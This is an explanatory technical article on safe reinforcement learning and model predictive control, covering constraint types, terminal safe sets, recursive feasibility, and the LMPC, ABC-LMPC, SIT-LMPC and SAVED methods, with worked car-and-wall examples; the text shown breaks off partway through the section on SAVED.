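# Learned safety and value estimates for satisfying constraints in safe reinforcement learning

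## Why an agent must predict safety beyond its planning horizon

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error while staying within set limits. The agent is usually a robot, such as an arm, a drone or a legged machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Outside a simulator, a fall during this process can break the robot, and a collision can hurt a person. The limits therefore have to hold while the agent is still learning, when its behaviour is least reliable.

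Since 2016, researchers have built methods that learn to estimate, from recorded attempts at a task, which states or actions are safe and how much reward or cost to expect from a state onwards. A planner or trained policy uses both estimates to choose actions. Both estimates matter because a robot can predict the consequences of its actions only a short way ahead, and by the time a collision comes within that range, it may be too late to brake.

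### States, policies and values

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which for a car might include its position and speed. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. One run from start to finish is an episode.

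Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted total from a state s onwards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The action-value Q(s, a) is the value when the first action is fixed as well. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Because of this recursion, a program can learn values from single recorded steps without waiting for the end of an episode.

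A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c(s, a), for example 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and a condition on that cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven commonly used versions of this condition, and two methods called "safe" may satisfy quite different conditions.

### Three kinds of constraint

An expected-cost limit requires the average discounted total of safety costs to stay below a threshold. It is among the most popular constraints, partly because the cost total has the same mathematical form as the reward total. An algorithm can therefore subtract a weighted cost from the reward and optimise the result with existing tools.

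A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. An every-state requirement is stricter, because the agent must satisfy the limit at each step with probability 1.

Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes. Robot A collides in ten of them, for one time step each. Robot B collides in only one but stays jammed against the obstacle for ten steps. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so with undiscounted steps they either both meet a limit on expected cost or both exceed it. Their violation rates (the share of episodes with a violation) are 10% for Robot A and 1% for Robot B, so only Robot B would meet a chance constraint set at 1%. Neither would meet a requirement that every state be safe.

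One of the first two conditions implies the other. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. As Wachi and colleagues show, keeping that expected number below 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. A low violation probability does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps, as Robot B illustrates. Discounting weakens the guarantee, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives how much of it remains. For an episode of about 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a 1% target guarantees only that the violation probability is at most about 30%, because a violation near the end adds little to the discounted total. A tighter threshold can restore the 1% guarantee, but it makes the agent more cautious.

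The chance constraint is closer to what an engineer wants, but people still use the expected-cost form because whether anything went wrong in an episode is a sparse signal. When Mestres and colleagues trained directly on that signal, learning tended to stall, and they went back to a cumulative cost designed to imply the probability they wanted.

Satisfying the limit in every state is difficult because a state can satisfy it now and still have no safe continuation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar et al., 2026) therefore calls a state feasible only if some policy satisfies the constraint at every future step from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads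 to one, as when a car has not yet touched a pedestrian but will hit them even under full braking. An engineer can usually list the violations in advance, but listing the irrecoverable states requires knowledge of how the system moves.

### Planning a short way ahead

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a common way to choose actions with a model of the system. The controller measures the current state and uses the model to predict where various sequences of N actions would lead. Among the sequences that satisfy the constraints it picks the cheapest, executes only the first action, measures the new state and solves the whole problem again. N is the planning horizon. Control engineers usually minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and they write the problem as follows, with ℓ for the cost of each step:

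minimise ℓ(s₀, a₀) + … + ℓ(s_N−1, a_N−1) + V(s_N)

subject to: each next state follows from the model; every planned state and action is within limits; and s_N lies in a set S.

The last term of the sum is the terminal cost. It represents the cost of everything that happens after the plan ends, so that the controller does not slightly lower the plan's cost by ending in a state it cannot recover from. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an approximation to the value function over an infinite future. Engineers can compute that function exactly for a deterministic linear system with quadratic costs, but for most robots they have to learn it from data. The terminal constraint requires s_N to lie in S. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses both the terminal cost and the terminal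 constraint, and builds them from earlier runs of the same task.

The planner must still search for a good action sequence. When the model is a neural network, it often uses the cross-entropy method, which *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck, 2025) describes step by step. The planner draws perhaps 100 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, simulates each one with the model and adds up its cost. It keeps the ten with the lowest cost, called the elite set, and fits a new Gaussian to them. It then draws the next batch from this new distribution, which concentrates on the more promising region, and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds. Finally, it executes the first action of the best sequence. At the next time step, it can start the search from the old plan, shifted forward by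 one step.

The method needs a model that runs forward but no derivatives, and it can handle constraints by giving a very large penalty to any sequence that breaks one. However, it needs many samples, and random sampling tends to produce jerky motion. The experiments in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) still mostly use it, with three rounds of refinement and a new plan at every control step.

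### A car, a wall and a two-second plan

Suppose a car can change its speed by at most 1 m/s at the start of each second, and then holds that speed for the second. It is moving at 3 m/s, 9.5 m from a wall. Its controller plans two seconds at a time and chooses plans that cover more distance.

One possible plan is to accelerate and then brake. The car travels 4 m at speed 4, then 3 m at speed 3. After these 7 m it is 2.5 m from the wall, so the plan contains no collision. But the car is still moving at speed 3. Under full braking it would travel another 2 m, then 1 m, before stopping, so it needs 3 m and has only 2.5 m. In general, stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres.

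A terminal constraint requires the distance left at the end of a plan to be at least the stopping distance at the final speed.

| Two-second plan | Final speed | Distance left (m) | Distance to stop (m) | Terminal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, accelerate | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | Fails |
| Accelerate, brake | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Fails |
| Hold, hold | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | Passes |
| Hold, brake | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Passes |
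| Brake, brake | 1 | 6.5 | 0 | Passes |

None of the five plans hits the wall within two seconds, so without the terminal constraint, a controller that maximizes distance would choose to accelerate twice. Replanning after the first second would not prevent a collision. The car would be at speed 4 with 5.5 m left and would need 6 m to stop, so the collision would already be unavoidable, although still three seconds away under full braking.

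With the constraint in place, the controller can hold speed for a second and then brake. After that first second, the car is at speed 3 with 6.5 m left, and the controller has a valid new plan, which is to brake as planned and then brake again. Braking again always works here because braking from speed v uses v − 1 metres of road and shortens the stopping distance by the same amount, so the car never leaves the set of states from which it can stop.

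A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. In model predictive control (MPC), each plan must end in a terminal set. Derajić (2026) explains in the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that if this set is controlled-invariant and a feasible plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. This property is called recursive feasibility. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general argument, in which the controller drops the action already executed, shifts the rest of the plan forward, and appends an action that keeps the final state in the set. The argument assumes an exact model and constraints that do not change.

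If the car's brakes were sometimes weaker than the model predicts, the stopping rule would accept some unsafe states. One remedy is a smaller terminal set that remains valid for every plausible version of the system. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) applies this to a vehicle that must stay between two boundaries. The vehicle risked reaching a state near the edge from which no available control policy could keep it inside, but with the smaller terminal set it stayed within bounds.

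### Two ways to avoid learning a safe set

A one-line formula describes the safe set for a car on a straight road, but nobody has such a formula for a robot arm with six joints. This raises the question of whether a simpler rule would be enough.

One simple rule is to require every plan to end at a standstill. This needs no learning and is safe wherever standing still is safe, but it is slow. If every two-second plan must end at speed 0, a car starting from rest can never exceed speed 1, however far away the wall is. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, using a simulated robot arm that started from 400 random positions and had to reach a point close to a ball and the ground. With no terminal constraint and a horizon of 15 steps (75 milliseconds), almost 70% of the tasks ended in a collision or with a joint at its limit. The standstill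 rule never failed, but at a horizon of 45 steps its cost was more than 30% above the best achievable. Controllers that used a learned safe set came within about 15 to 18% of the best achievable cost.

Those controllers sometimes failed. Their safe set was a neural network trained on 600,000 computed states, and Lunardi and colleagues stress that the theoretical guarantee holds only if the set is exactly controlled-invariant, which a learned set generally is not. Failures with their most reliable controller fell below 2% only after they shrank the learned set by a margin of more than 30% and added an emergency stopping manoeuvre. Learned safe sets usually allow faster motion than a standstill rule, but with a measured failure rate instead of a proof of safety.

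The other simple rule is to plan further ahead. In the car example, a four-second horizon is long enough to reveal the problem, because the car travels 10 m even if it brakes fully after the first acceleration. Thomas and colleagues argue that a longer horizon is enough for many tasks; a car, for example, only needs to look ahead as far as the time it takes to stop. They prove that a large enough finite penalty for violations then makes safe actions the better choice. The required penalty rises steeply with the delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.1 if the violation occurs within 10 steps, about 1.7 for 100 steps and about 151 for 500.

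Predicting further ahead takes more computation, as Derajić notes, and prediction errors compound because the model takes its own slightly wrong output as the input for the next step. Thomas and colleagues kept their simulated rollouts to ten steps for that reason. On four simulated locomotion tasks, their agent earned similar or better rewards than several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the safety violations. The agent also learned a value function in which the penalty for a fall lowered the value of earlier states, so a learned estimate helped it account for falls beyond the ten steps.

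### Evidence from past successes and past failures

If a safe set has to come from data, recorded trajectories offer two sorts of evidence, and they differ in strength.

If a run reaches its goal without a violation, every state along it had a safe continuation, because the robot took one. In a deterministic system, the robot can repeat that continuation. Rosolia and Borrelli store such states in a "sampled safe set". States outside this set may also be safe, but a controller that relies only on recorded states will stay close to what it has done before.

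A run that ended in a violation is weaker evidence about its earlier states. Suppose the car is at speed 3 with 3.5 m to go, holds its speed and crashes within two seconds. The starting state was still recoverable, since immediate braking would have stopped the car after 3 m. The record only shows that a car following this policy from this state tends to crash. A safety critic generalises from many such records to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation after an action. The worst-case safety value instead describes the outcome when the agent acts as safely as possible, so learning it requires estimating outcomes under behaviour that may be safer than the behaviour that produced the data.

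An agent that learns from failures also needs a source of them. Thomas and colleagues object to model-free methods because these typically must violate constraints before they learn to avoid doing so. Successful runs are easier to collect, because a cautious operator can usually produce a few, but a record of only successes contains no examples of where the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior lies. Datasets such as those Keswani and colleagues use contain both safe and unsafe trajectories.

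### Distribution shift

Both sorts of evidence cover only recorded states and actions. Distribution shift is the difference between those and the states and actions that the current policy produces. It arises almost by design, because the policy is meant to learn to behave differently from the data, usually faster or more directly.

In the car example, this can go wrong if all recordings come from drivers who stayed at speed 3 or below. The stopping distances at speeds 2 and 3 are 1 m and 3 m. A straight line through those two points fits the recordings exactly, but it predicts 9 m at speed 6, where the car needs 15 m. A car relying on this estimate at speed 6 would brake too late and hit the wall.

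A program that compares many actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted danger tends to choose an action whose danger the estimate understates, and the largest errors are likely to be among actions absent from the data. Keswani and colleagues describe this effect for learned hazard values and respond by restricting the comparison to actions that the dataset represents. Good average accuracy offers little protection against such errors. Derajić points out that a small error near the boundary of the safe set can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe, and that a low error on test samples guarantees nothing between the samples or outside the range of the training data. One common response is a conservative estimate, biased towards predicting danger where data are sparse, but too strong a bias leaves the robot unable to try anything new.

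### Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy

Two agents can end up with equally safe policies even if one crashed far more often while learning. For example, one might crash in 400 of its first 1,000 episodes and never again, while the other never crashes. Testing only the finished policies would not reveal the earlier crashes, which would mean 400 repairs on real hardware.

Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when they aim to ensure safety. Some aim to reach the required level of safety after convergence and only encourage it before then; these mostly limit a cumulative cost. Others try to guarantee safety during training as well, typically with a constraint on every step. Mestres and colleagues observe that the standard constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. They prove that, with high probability, their own method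 keeps a policy that starts out safe within a margin of the limit after every update. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on how many episodes the agent collects between updates. They acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet some of the assumptions. They trained the policies in simulation before moving them to hardware, so the violations during training caused no damage.

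Offline learning avoids the risk of unsafe actions only during training, when the agent learns from stored trajectories and takes no actions. Wachi and colleagues count such methods as inherently safe during training. The risk returns when the agent first acts in the real environment. If the agent keeps learning there, the risk returns at every later step, because each update can move the policy further from the data behind its safety estimate. If the stored trajectories include failures on a real robot, a count of violations that starts with the first online episode also omits those earlier violations.

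## How Learning Model Predictive Control builds a safe set from past successes

Rosolia and Borrelli proposed Learning Model Predictive Control (LMPC) in 2016 for machines that repeat one task, such as a car driving laps of the same track. The controller stores the states of every run that reached the goal, and each new plan must end in one of those states. From there the controller can follow the rest of the earlier run if it finds nothing better.

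In its basic form, LMPC learns a safe set and a value function but not a model, so an engineer must supply exact equations of motion along with one successful run. Every run starts in the same state and has the same limits and costs. The supplied run can be slow. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest generating it with a simple controller that follows the track at very low speed. Iterative learning control, an older approach to repeated tasks, reduces the error in following a path chosen in advance. LMPC doesn't need such a path, which is useful in racing because nobody knows the fastest line beforehand.

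### The stored states and their costs

The sampled safe set, SS, contains every state on every successful run so far. Each stored state has a cost-to-go, which is the total cost the run went on to pay between that state and the goal. If several runs passed through the same state, the lowest figure counts:

Q(s) = the lowest recorded cost-to-go at s, if s is in SS

Q(s) = ∞, if s is not in SS

This Q is a value function of the state alone, unlike the action-value Q(s, a) of reinforcement learning. Its values are all recorded from past runs, with none fitted or interpolated.

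At every time step the controller solves the planning problem from the previous section, with Q as the terminal cost and SS as the terminal set:

minimise ℓ(s₀, a₀) + … + ℓ(s_N−1, a_N−1) + Q(s_N), with s_N in SS

The step cost ℓ is zero at the goal, where the machine can stay at rest, and positive everywhere else. Only the last state of the plan must be a stored state. The earlier states may be new, and they join the set if the run succeeds, so the set never shrinks.

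Suppose the car from the previous section must start from rest and stop at a mark 6 m ahead, with a wall just behind the mark. It can change its speed by at most 1 m/s at the start of each second, and each second adds 1 to the cost. In the recorded run, it drives at 1 m/s and takes 7 seconds. The table shows the next run, with a planning horizon of two seconds.

| Time (s) | Position and speed | Planned end state | Cost of the plan, with Q | Time so far plus plan |
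|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m, 0 m/s | 2 m, 1 m/s | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 m, 1 m/s | 4 m, 1 m/s | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 m, 2 m/s | 6 m, 1 m/s | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 m, 2 m/s | 6 m, 0 m/s | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 m, 1 m/s | 6 m, 0 m/s | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 |

The new run takes 5 seconds, which is the fastest possible. The car could reach 2 m/s, a speed not in the record, because each plan returned to a recorded state afterwards. With a horizon of one second, every next state would have to be a recorded one, and the car would repeat the slow run forever.

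### Why a safe plan always exists

The proof of recursive feasibility uses induction. The base case assumes that every run starts from the same state and that a first successful run is available. At time 0, the car could copy the first N actions of that run, which respect all the limits and end in a stored state, so at least one valid plan exists.

Now suppose a valid plan exists at time t, with actions a_t, …, a_t+N−1 and final state z. Since z is a stored state, some earlier run took an action b there and moved on to a state z′, which is stored as well. The controller executes a_t, and if the model is exact, the car arrives in the predicted state. The shifted plan from the previous section, with b as the added action, is then valid at time t + 1:

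a_t+1, …, a_t+N−1, b

The stored action b respected the limits when the earlier run used it, and it leads to z′, which is in SS. A valid plan at one time step therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next, and so on through the whole run. The controller does not have to follow this shifted plan, because the guarantee only requires that the plan exists.

An inexact model breaks the repeating step. If the car lands even slightly away from the predicted state, the old actions may no longer lead to z, and the stored action b may not be available. Rosolia and Borrelli state that disturbances void all the guarantees, as they do for other predictive controllers designed without accounting for them.

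### Why the cost cannot rise

Let P_t be the cost of the best plan at time t, including Q at its end, and let J_old and J_new be the total costs of the previous and new runs. The proof compares P₀ with both totals.

At time 0, the controller could copy the first N steps of the previous run. At the state where that copy ends, Q is no larger than the cost the previous run accumulated from there on. The best plan has a total cost no higher than this copy's, so P₀ ≤ J_old.

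During the run, consider the shifted plan again, and take b from the run with the lowest cost-to-go at z. The shifted plan no longer includes the cost of the action just executed. It adds the cost of b, but Q falls by at least that amount between z and z′. Hence

P_t+1 ≤ P_t − ℓ(s_t, a_t)

Every step thus lowers the cost of the best plan by at least what the controller pays for that step. No plan has a negative cost, so the payments over the whole run cannot add up to more than P₀. Together the two results give

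J_new ≤ P₀ ≤ J_old

In the car example, these figures are 5, 7 and 7. The inequality for P_t also implies that the car approaches the goal, because P_t keeps falling while the car is not there.

The proof relies on the exact model for the shifted plan and on the fixed start for the cost comparison at time 0. A run that began elsewhere would still stay within the limits if a valid plan existed from there, but its cost could not be compared with that of an earlier run.

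### Two test problems

Rosolia and Borrelli first tested the method on a double integrator, a point on a line whose state is its position and velocity and whose action is its acceleration. The point starts at position −3.95 with velocity −0.05 and must come to rest at 0, keeping its position and velocity between −4 and 4 and its acceleration between −1 and 1. The first step takes it exactly to the position limit of −4, whatever the controller does. The cost of each step is the sum of the squares of position, velocity and acceleration.

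With a horizon of four steps, the cost fell from 57.196 in the supplied run to 49.931 in the first learning run and settled at 49.916. The first learning run accounted for 99.8% of the improvement. The trajectory stopped changing after nine iterations, during which the number of stored points grew from 62 to 182. At every step, the final trajectory lay within 0.00002 of the exact optimum, which Rosolia and Borrelli had computed separately.

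The other problem used a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with a heading and a speed. The car had to travel 54 units around an elliptical obstacle in as few steps as possible, starting and ending at rest. A brute-force search produced a first run of 39 steps. The next runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16 steps, and later runs were no shorter. In the final run, the car accelerated until about halfway and then braked. Even with no obstacle, a car with this acceleration limit needs at least 15 steps to cover the distance, so at most one more step could be saved.

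Rosolia and Borrelli also ran the Dubins problem with the acceleration limit unknown to the controller. They added an estimate of the limit to the state and a penalty for estimation error to the cost function. After seven iterations, the controller had identified the limit and again needed 16 steps. The method can thus work when the form of the dynamics is known but one parameter is not, although this test was a simulation without noise.

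### When the controller stops improving too early

Even if the cost never rises from one run to the next, it can settle above the optimum. The double-integrator problem is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two permitted trajectories is also permitted and costs no more than the same weighted average of their costs. In a convex problem, a trajectory that no small change can improve is optimal. An obstacle makes the problem nonconvex, because the average of a route passing on the left and one passing on the right runs through the obstacle. A controller whose first run went left may keep improving the left-hand route and never find a faster one on the right, because it only considers plans that return to a recorded state within N steps. For such problems, Rosolia and Borrelli claim only local optimality. They checked the Dubins result with a separate solver, but started it from the trajectory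 they had already found, so the check could not rule out a better route elsewhere.

The horizon matters even in convex problems. In a later paper on linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli tested the controller on a double integrator with different horizons. With three or four steps, the controller reached the optimum, but with two it stopped about 0.13% above the lowest possible cost, after 44 iterations. A likely reason is that two accelerations are just enough to reach a given position and speed, so choosing the end state fixes the whole plan.

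*On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller* (Rosolia, Lian and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that rules out such early stops for linear systems with quadratic costs. The constraints that bind along a stretch of N − 1 steps must be linearly independent, which roughly means the plan keeps some freedom between its endpoints. If the condition holds, the cost falls strictly with every run until the trajectory is optimal over an infinite horizon. An engineer can check the condition once the runs have stopped changing, and lengthen the horizon if it fails. The optimality condition in the 2016 paper was much narrower, since it holds only when no action is at its limit.

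### Choosing among separate points

If the set has 182 stored points, a plan can end at any one of them. To choose one, a solver gives each point a yes-or-no variable and requires exactly one yes. This makes the problem a mixed-integer programme, which combines discrete choices with continuous quantities such as acceleration. Such problems are slow to solve, and the controller must solve a new one at every time step.

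Rosolia and Borrelli reduce the work by solving an ordinary problem for each candidate end point, which several processors can do in parallel. They also discard any stored state whose Q alone exceeds the cost of the previous plan. The cost of the best plan never rises during a run, so such a state cannot be the best place to end.

Rosolia and Borrelli's later paper gives a better remedy for linear systems, which is to replace the stored states with their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose stored action b₁ leads from z₁ to z₁′, and b₂ leads from z₂ to z₂′. In a linear system, the average of b₁ and b₂ leads from the average of z₁ and z₂ to the average of z₁′ and z₂′, which is also in the hull. The shifted plan from the feasibility proof therefore still works, with an averaged action at its end. The terminal cost of a state becomes the lowest weighted average of stored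 costs, over all weights that produce that state from the stored ones. On the double-integrator problem, using the hull cut the time to convergence from two hours to 40 seconds. *Iterative Learning Economic Model Predictive Control* (2018) also avoids the mixed-integer problem on this example.

For nonlinear systems the averaging argument fails, and the guarantees generally fail with it. In *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*, Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network V on the recorded runs and use it to define both the terminal set and the terminal cost. A plan may end wherever V is at most a threshold c. Training pushes V below c at safe states and above c at unsafe ones. It also requires that in each safe state some action keeps V from rising, and that V is at least the cost of the next step. To get enough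 safe examples, they draw a boundary around the recorded states and treat everything inside it as safe, including states that no run has visited.

In a Dubins-car simulation, the controller needed about 2 to 3 seconds of computation per run, excluding the training of the network between runs, against 96 to 398 seconds for the 2016 method. Its cost after four learning runs was slightly lower, at 2.88 against 3.02. However, its guarantees are weaker. The cost can now rise from one run to the next by an amount proportional to the errors in V. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.8 and horizon of 15, the bound is about 0.18 times the sum of the two largest errors. The feasibility proof also requires the conditions on V to hold throughout the certified region, but the training procedure tests them only at sampled points.

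### Disturbances

When disturbances are random, a successful run shows only that the actions taken were safe under the disturbances that occurred during that run. A gust of wind may have helped an earlier run past an obstacle, and the same action in the same state could end in a collision next time.

In *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019) build a safe set for linear systems whose disturbances have a known maximum size. For each visited state, they compute every state the system could reach over the planning horizon under any permitted disturbance. The new safe set is the convex hull of these reachable states and the previous safe set. The controller plans rules for reacting to disturbances instead of a fixed list of actions, and near the end of the plan it can switch to a safe policy that averages stored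 actions. The resulting safety guarantee holds for every disturbance up to the assumed maximum. The guarantee on cost is looser, giving only an upper bound, which never rises, on the cost the system would incur if no disturbance occurred.

The controller was tested on a double integrator with disturbances of up to 0.1 in both position and speed. The cost without disturbances fell from 863.4 to 827.9 over four iterations. In a separate experiment, the start moved further out at each iteration, to the most distant state in a given direction from which a valid plan still existed. After twelve iterations the safe set had grown to the edge of the permitted region, and 100 simulated runs with random disturbances produced no violation.

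The main obstacle is computation. In this example the disturbance set has four corners, so the reachable set can have up to 4ᵏ corners after k steps, or 64 after three and more than a million after ten. Even with a horizon of three, the controller took 4.6 seconds on average to choose an action. The safe policy alone took 5 milliseconds, and its control cost was only slightly higher, at 80 against 77.1. One could use the slow controller to build the safe set and the fast policy to operate the machine afterwards.

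### New start states and nonlinear systems

*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to nonlinear systems with random disturbances. It also lets the start and the goal change between runs, which are the "adjustable boundary conditions" in its name. The dynamics and the distribution of disturbances must still be known. In the theoretical version, the safe set contains every state that the previous controllers could have reached under any disturbance. The limits then hold for all disturbances, and the expected cost from a given start does not rise, although an individual run can have a higher cost than the one before.

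To reach a new start state, the controller plans a short excursion from a state in the safe set towards the desired start. The excursion must return to the safe set under any possible disturbances. A state near the end of the excursion, from which the controller can return within its planning horizon, becomes the next starting point. For a new goal, the controller reuses the parts of earlier runs that led into the new goal region.

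Nobody can compute these sets exactly for most nonlinear systems, so the implementation approximates them. It records five runs per iteration and includes any state within a fixed distance of a recorded one. This rule comes from SAVED, an earlier method for unknown dynamics. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with a large penalty for constraint violations, and an ensemble of five neural networks estimates the cost-to-go. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled set is not controlled-invariant under disturbances, so the proofs do not strictly apply to the implementation.

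In simulation, the method nevertheless reduced the average cost of steering a point mass around an obstacle from 42.58 in the demonstrations to about 20 after one iteration. For a seven-joint arm, the average cost fell from 37.77 to about 18. Within 16 iterations, the point mass could also reach the goal from 70 units away, up from 25. Neither system violated a constraint during learning. A controller also learned to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum without any demonstration, by expanding its safe set outwards from the hanging position.

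Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-LMPC*, ran ABC-LMPC on a simulated race car with noisy sensors and controls, and it frequently left the track partway through learning. They attribute this mainly to the planner, which follows the single best-scoring sampled trajectory. On a race track, that trajectory often runs close to the edge, where a small disturbance can cause a crash. ABC-LMPC did not hit the obstacle in their simpler point-mass test without noise, so it probably avoided violations in the earlier experiments because those tasks left more room for error.

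SIT-LMPC averages all sampled action sequences, giving much more weight to those with lower objective values. At every time step, it also adjusts the penalty for constraint violations by trying many penalty weights in parallel. Among the resulting plans that satisfy the constraints, it keeps the one with the lowest objective value. If none do, it takes the plan with the smallest violation. The simulated car was slow with a fixed high penalty and unsafe with a fixed low one. With the adaptive penalty, it stayed on the track through all 150 iterations while its lap times fell.

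Zang and colleagues then drove a one-fifth-scale car on grass, starting from laps of 52 seconds at 2 m/s. SIT-LMPC raised the average speed by 75% and remained safe, while ABC-LMPC did not converge without crashing. The evidence for safety is only experimental, because the terminal set is the convex hull of recorded states, which has no guarantee for a nonlinear car. The equations of motion came from measurements of the car and were somewhat inaccurate, so the method tolerated some model error. It still needed a model before the first lap, and Zang and colleagues leave systems with unknown dynamics to future work.

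## How SAVED learns a safe set when the dynamics are unknown

LMPC needs accurate equations of motion, which are not available for many robots. The da Vinci surgical robot, for example, moves its instruments with cables that stretch and rub, so the same command does not always produce the same motion. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020; preprint 2019) keeps the structure of LMPC and learns the missing parts from data.

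The user supplies a modest number of demonstrations, which may be slow but must not violate any constraints, and a function that checks whether a given state violates one. The cost is 1 for each time step outside the goal and 0 inside it, so the user doesn't have to design a measure of progress towards the goal.

| Part of the controller | LMPC (2016) | SAVED |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Exact equations | Five neural networks |
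| Terminal cost | Lowest recorded cost-to-go | Five more neural networks |
| Terminal set | The recorded states | All states near a recorded one |
| Limits on planned states | Hold in the one predicted trajectory | Hold in at least a fraction β of simulated trajectories |

### A dynamics model with error bars

SAVED takes its dynamics model from a method called PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, designed it to learn from few attempts. Each network receives the current state and action. For every number in the next state, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If the recorded value was s′, training minimises

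(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²

Prediction errors add more to the loss when σ is small, but the second term grows with σ, so training moves σ towards the size of the typical error. This spread describes randomness in the system itself, such as wheel slip, which remains no matter how much data the robot collects.

PETS handles uncertainty due to a lack of data separately, by training five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded steps. Where data are dense, all five fit nearly the same points and make similar predictions. Where data are sparse, their predictions can diverge, which indicates that the planner is leaving the region the data cover. Chua and colleagues compared several kinds of model on four simulated tasks, and ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest. A single network that did not predict a variance did worst. On a simulated running robot,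 PETS matched PPO, a standard model-free method, with about 1/125 of the data. For a physical robot, needing less data means far fewer attempts in which something can break.

The ensemble's uncertainty estimate becomes unreliable far from the training data. All five networks may err in the same direction there, and Chua and colleagues point out that the variance a network outputs for unfamiliar inputs is arbitrary.

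### From recorded costs to learned values

Unlike the lookup in LMPC, the value networks in SAVED estimate the cost-to-go from every state. Before the robot acts, SAVED fits them to the true cost-to-go in the demonstrations. With a cost of 1 for each step outside the goal, this is the number of such steps left in the demonstration.

These first values describe the demonstrator, and they become too pessimistic as the controller gets faster. SAVED therefore switches to temporal-difference learning once the robot collects its own data. The training target for a state s is the cost of one step plus the current estimate at the next state s′:

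target for V(s) = C(s) + V(s′)

Suppose a demonstration needed 30 more steps from state s, but the new controller moves from s to a state with an estimated cost of 20. The target for s becomes 21, one for the step plus the remaining 20, and training lowers the estimate for s from 30 towards 21. Later updates also lower the estimates for the states before s, so the robot can combine the best parts of several runs.

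However, the targets now contain the networks' errors. Unlike a recorded cost-to-go, which some run achieved, a learned value can be lower than any achievable cost. Because the planner searches for the end state with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to select states whose cost is underestimated. The terminal set in SAVED therefore also protects the planner against these errors.

### A radius around each recorded state

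A robot subject to random disturbances will almost never land exactly on a recorded state. SAVED therefore turns the sampled safe set into a region by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded state and adds them up. SAVED uses a top-hat kernel, whose bump is flat within a radius α and zero outside. A plan may end wherever the total density is above zero, which means at any state within distance α of a recorded one.

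The radius α, called the kernel width, is a guess about how far safety extends around a recorded state. In the earlier example, a car moving at 3 m/s needs 3 m to stop. Suppose a successful run includes a state where the car is moving at that speed and is 3.5 m from the wall. If α = 1 and a difference of 1 m counts as much as a difference of 1 m/s, the safe set also includes the state where the car has the same speed but is 2.6 m from the wall, which is too close to avoid a crash.

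Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the radius α for each environment. In their tests on a navigation task, the robot hardly explored when α was too small, so its dynamics model stayed poor and the planner struggled to reach recorded states further along the route. When α was too large, the robot entered states early in training from which it could not finish the task.

As in LMPC, SAVED adds new states to the set only after a successful run, but it also drops old ones by keeping a history of fixed length, which the user can adjust. Without an exact model, a recorded success is evidence about the controller that produced it. The networks have changed since then, so the current controller may no longer be able to finish the task from a state on a slow early demonstration.

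### One planning step

At every time step, SAVED solves the same planning problem as LMPC, but with the learned parts and with the expected cost in place of the exact one. The requirement that every planned state be within limits becomes

P(every planned state is within limits) ≥ β

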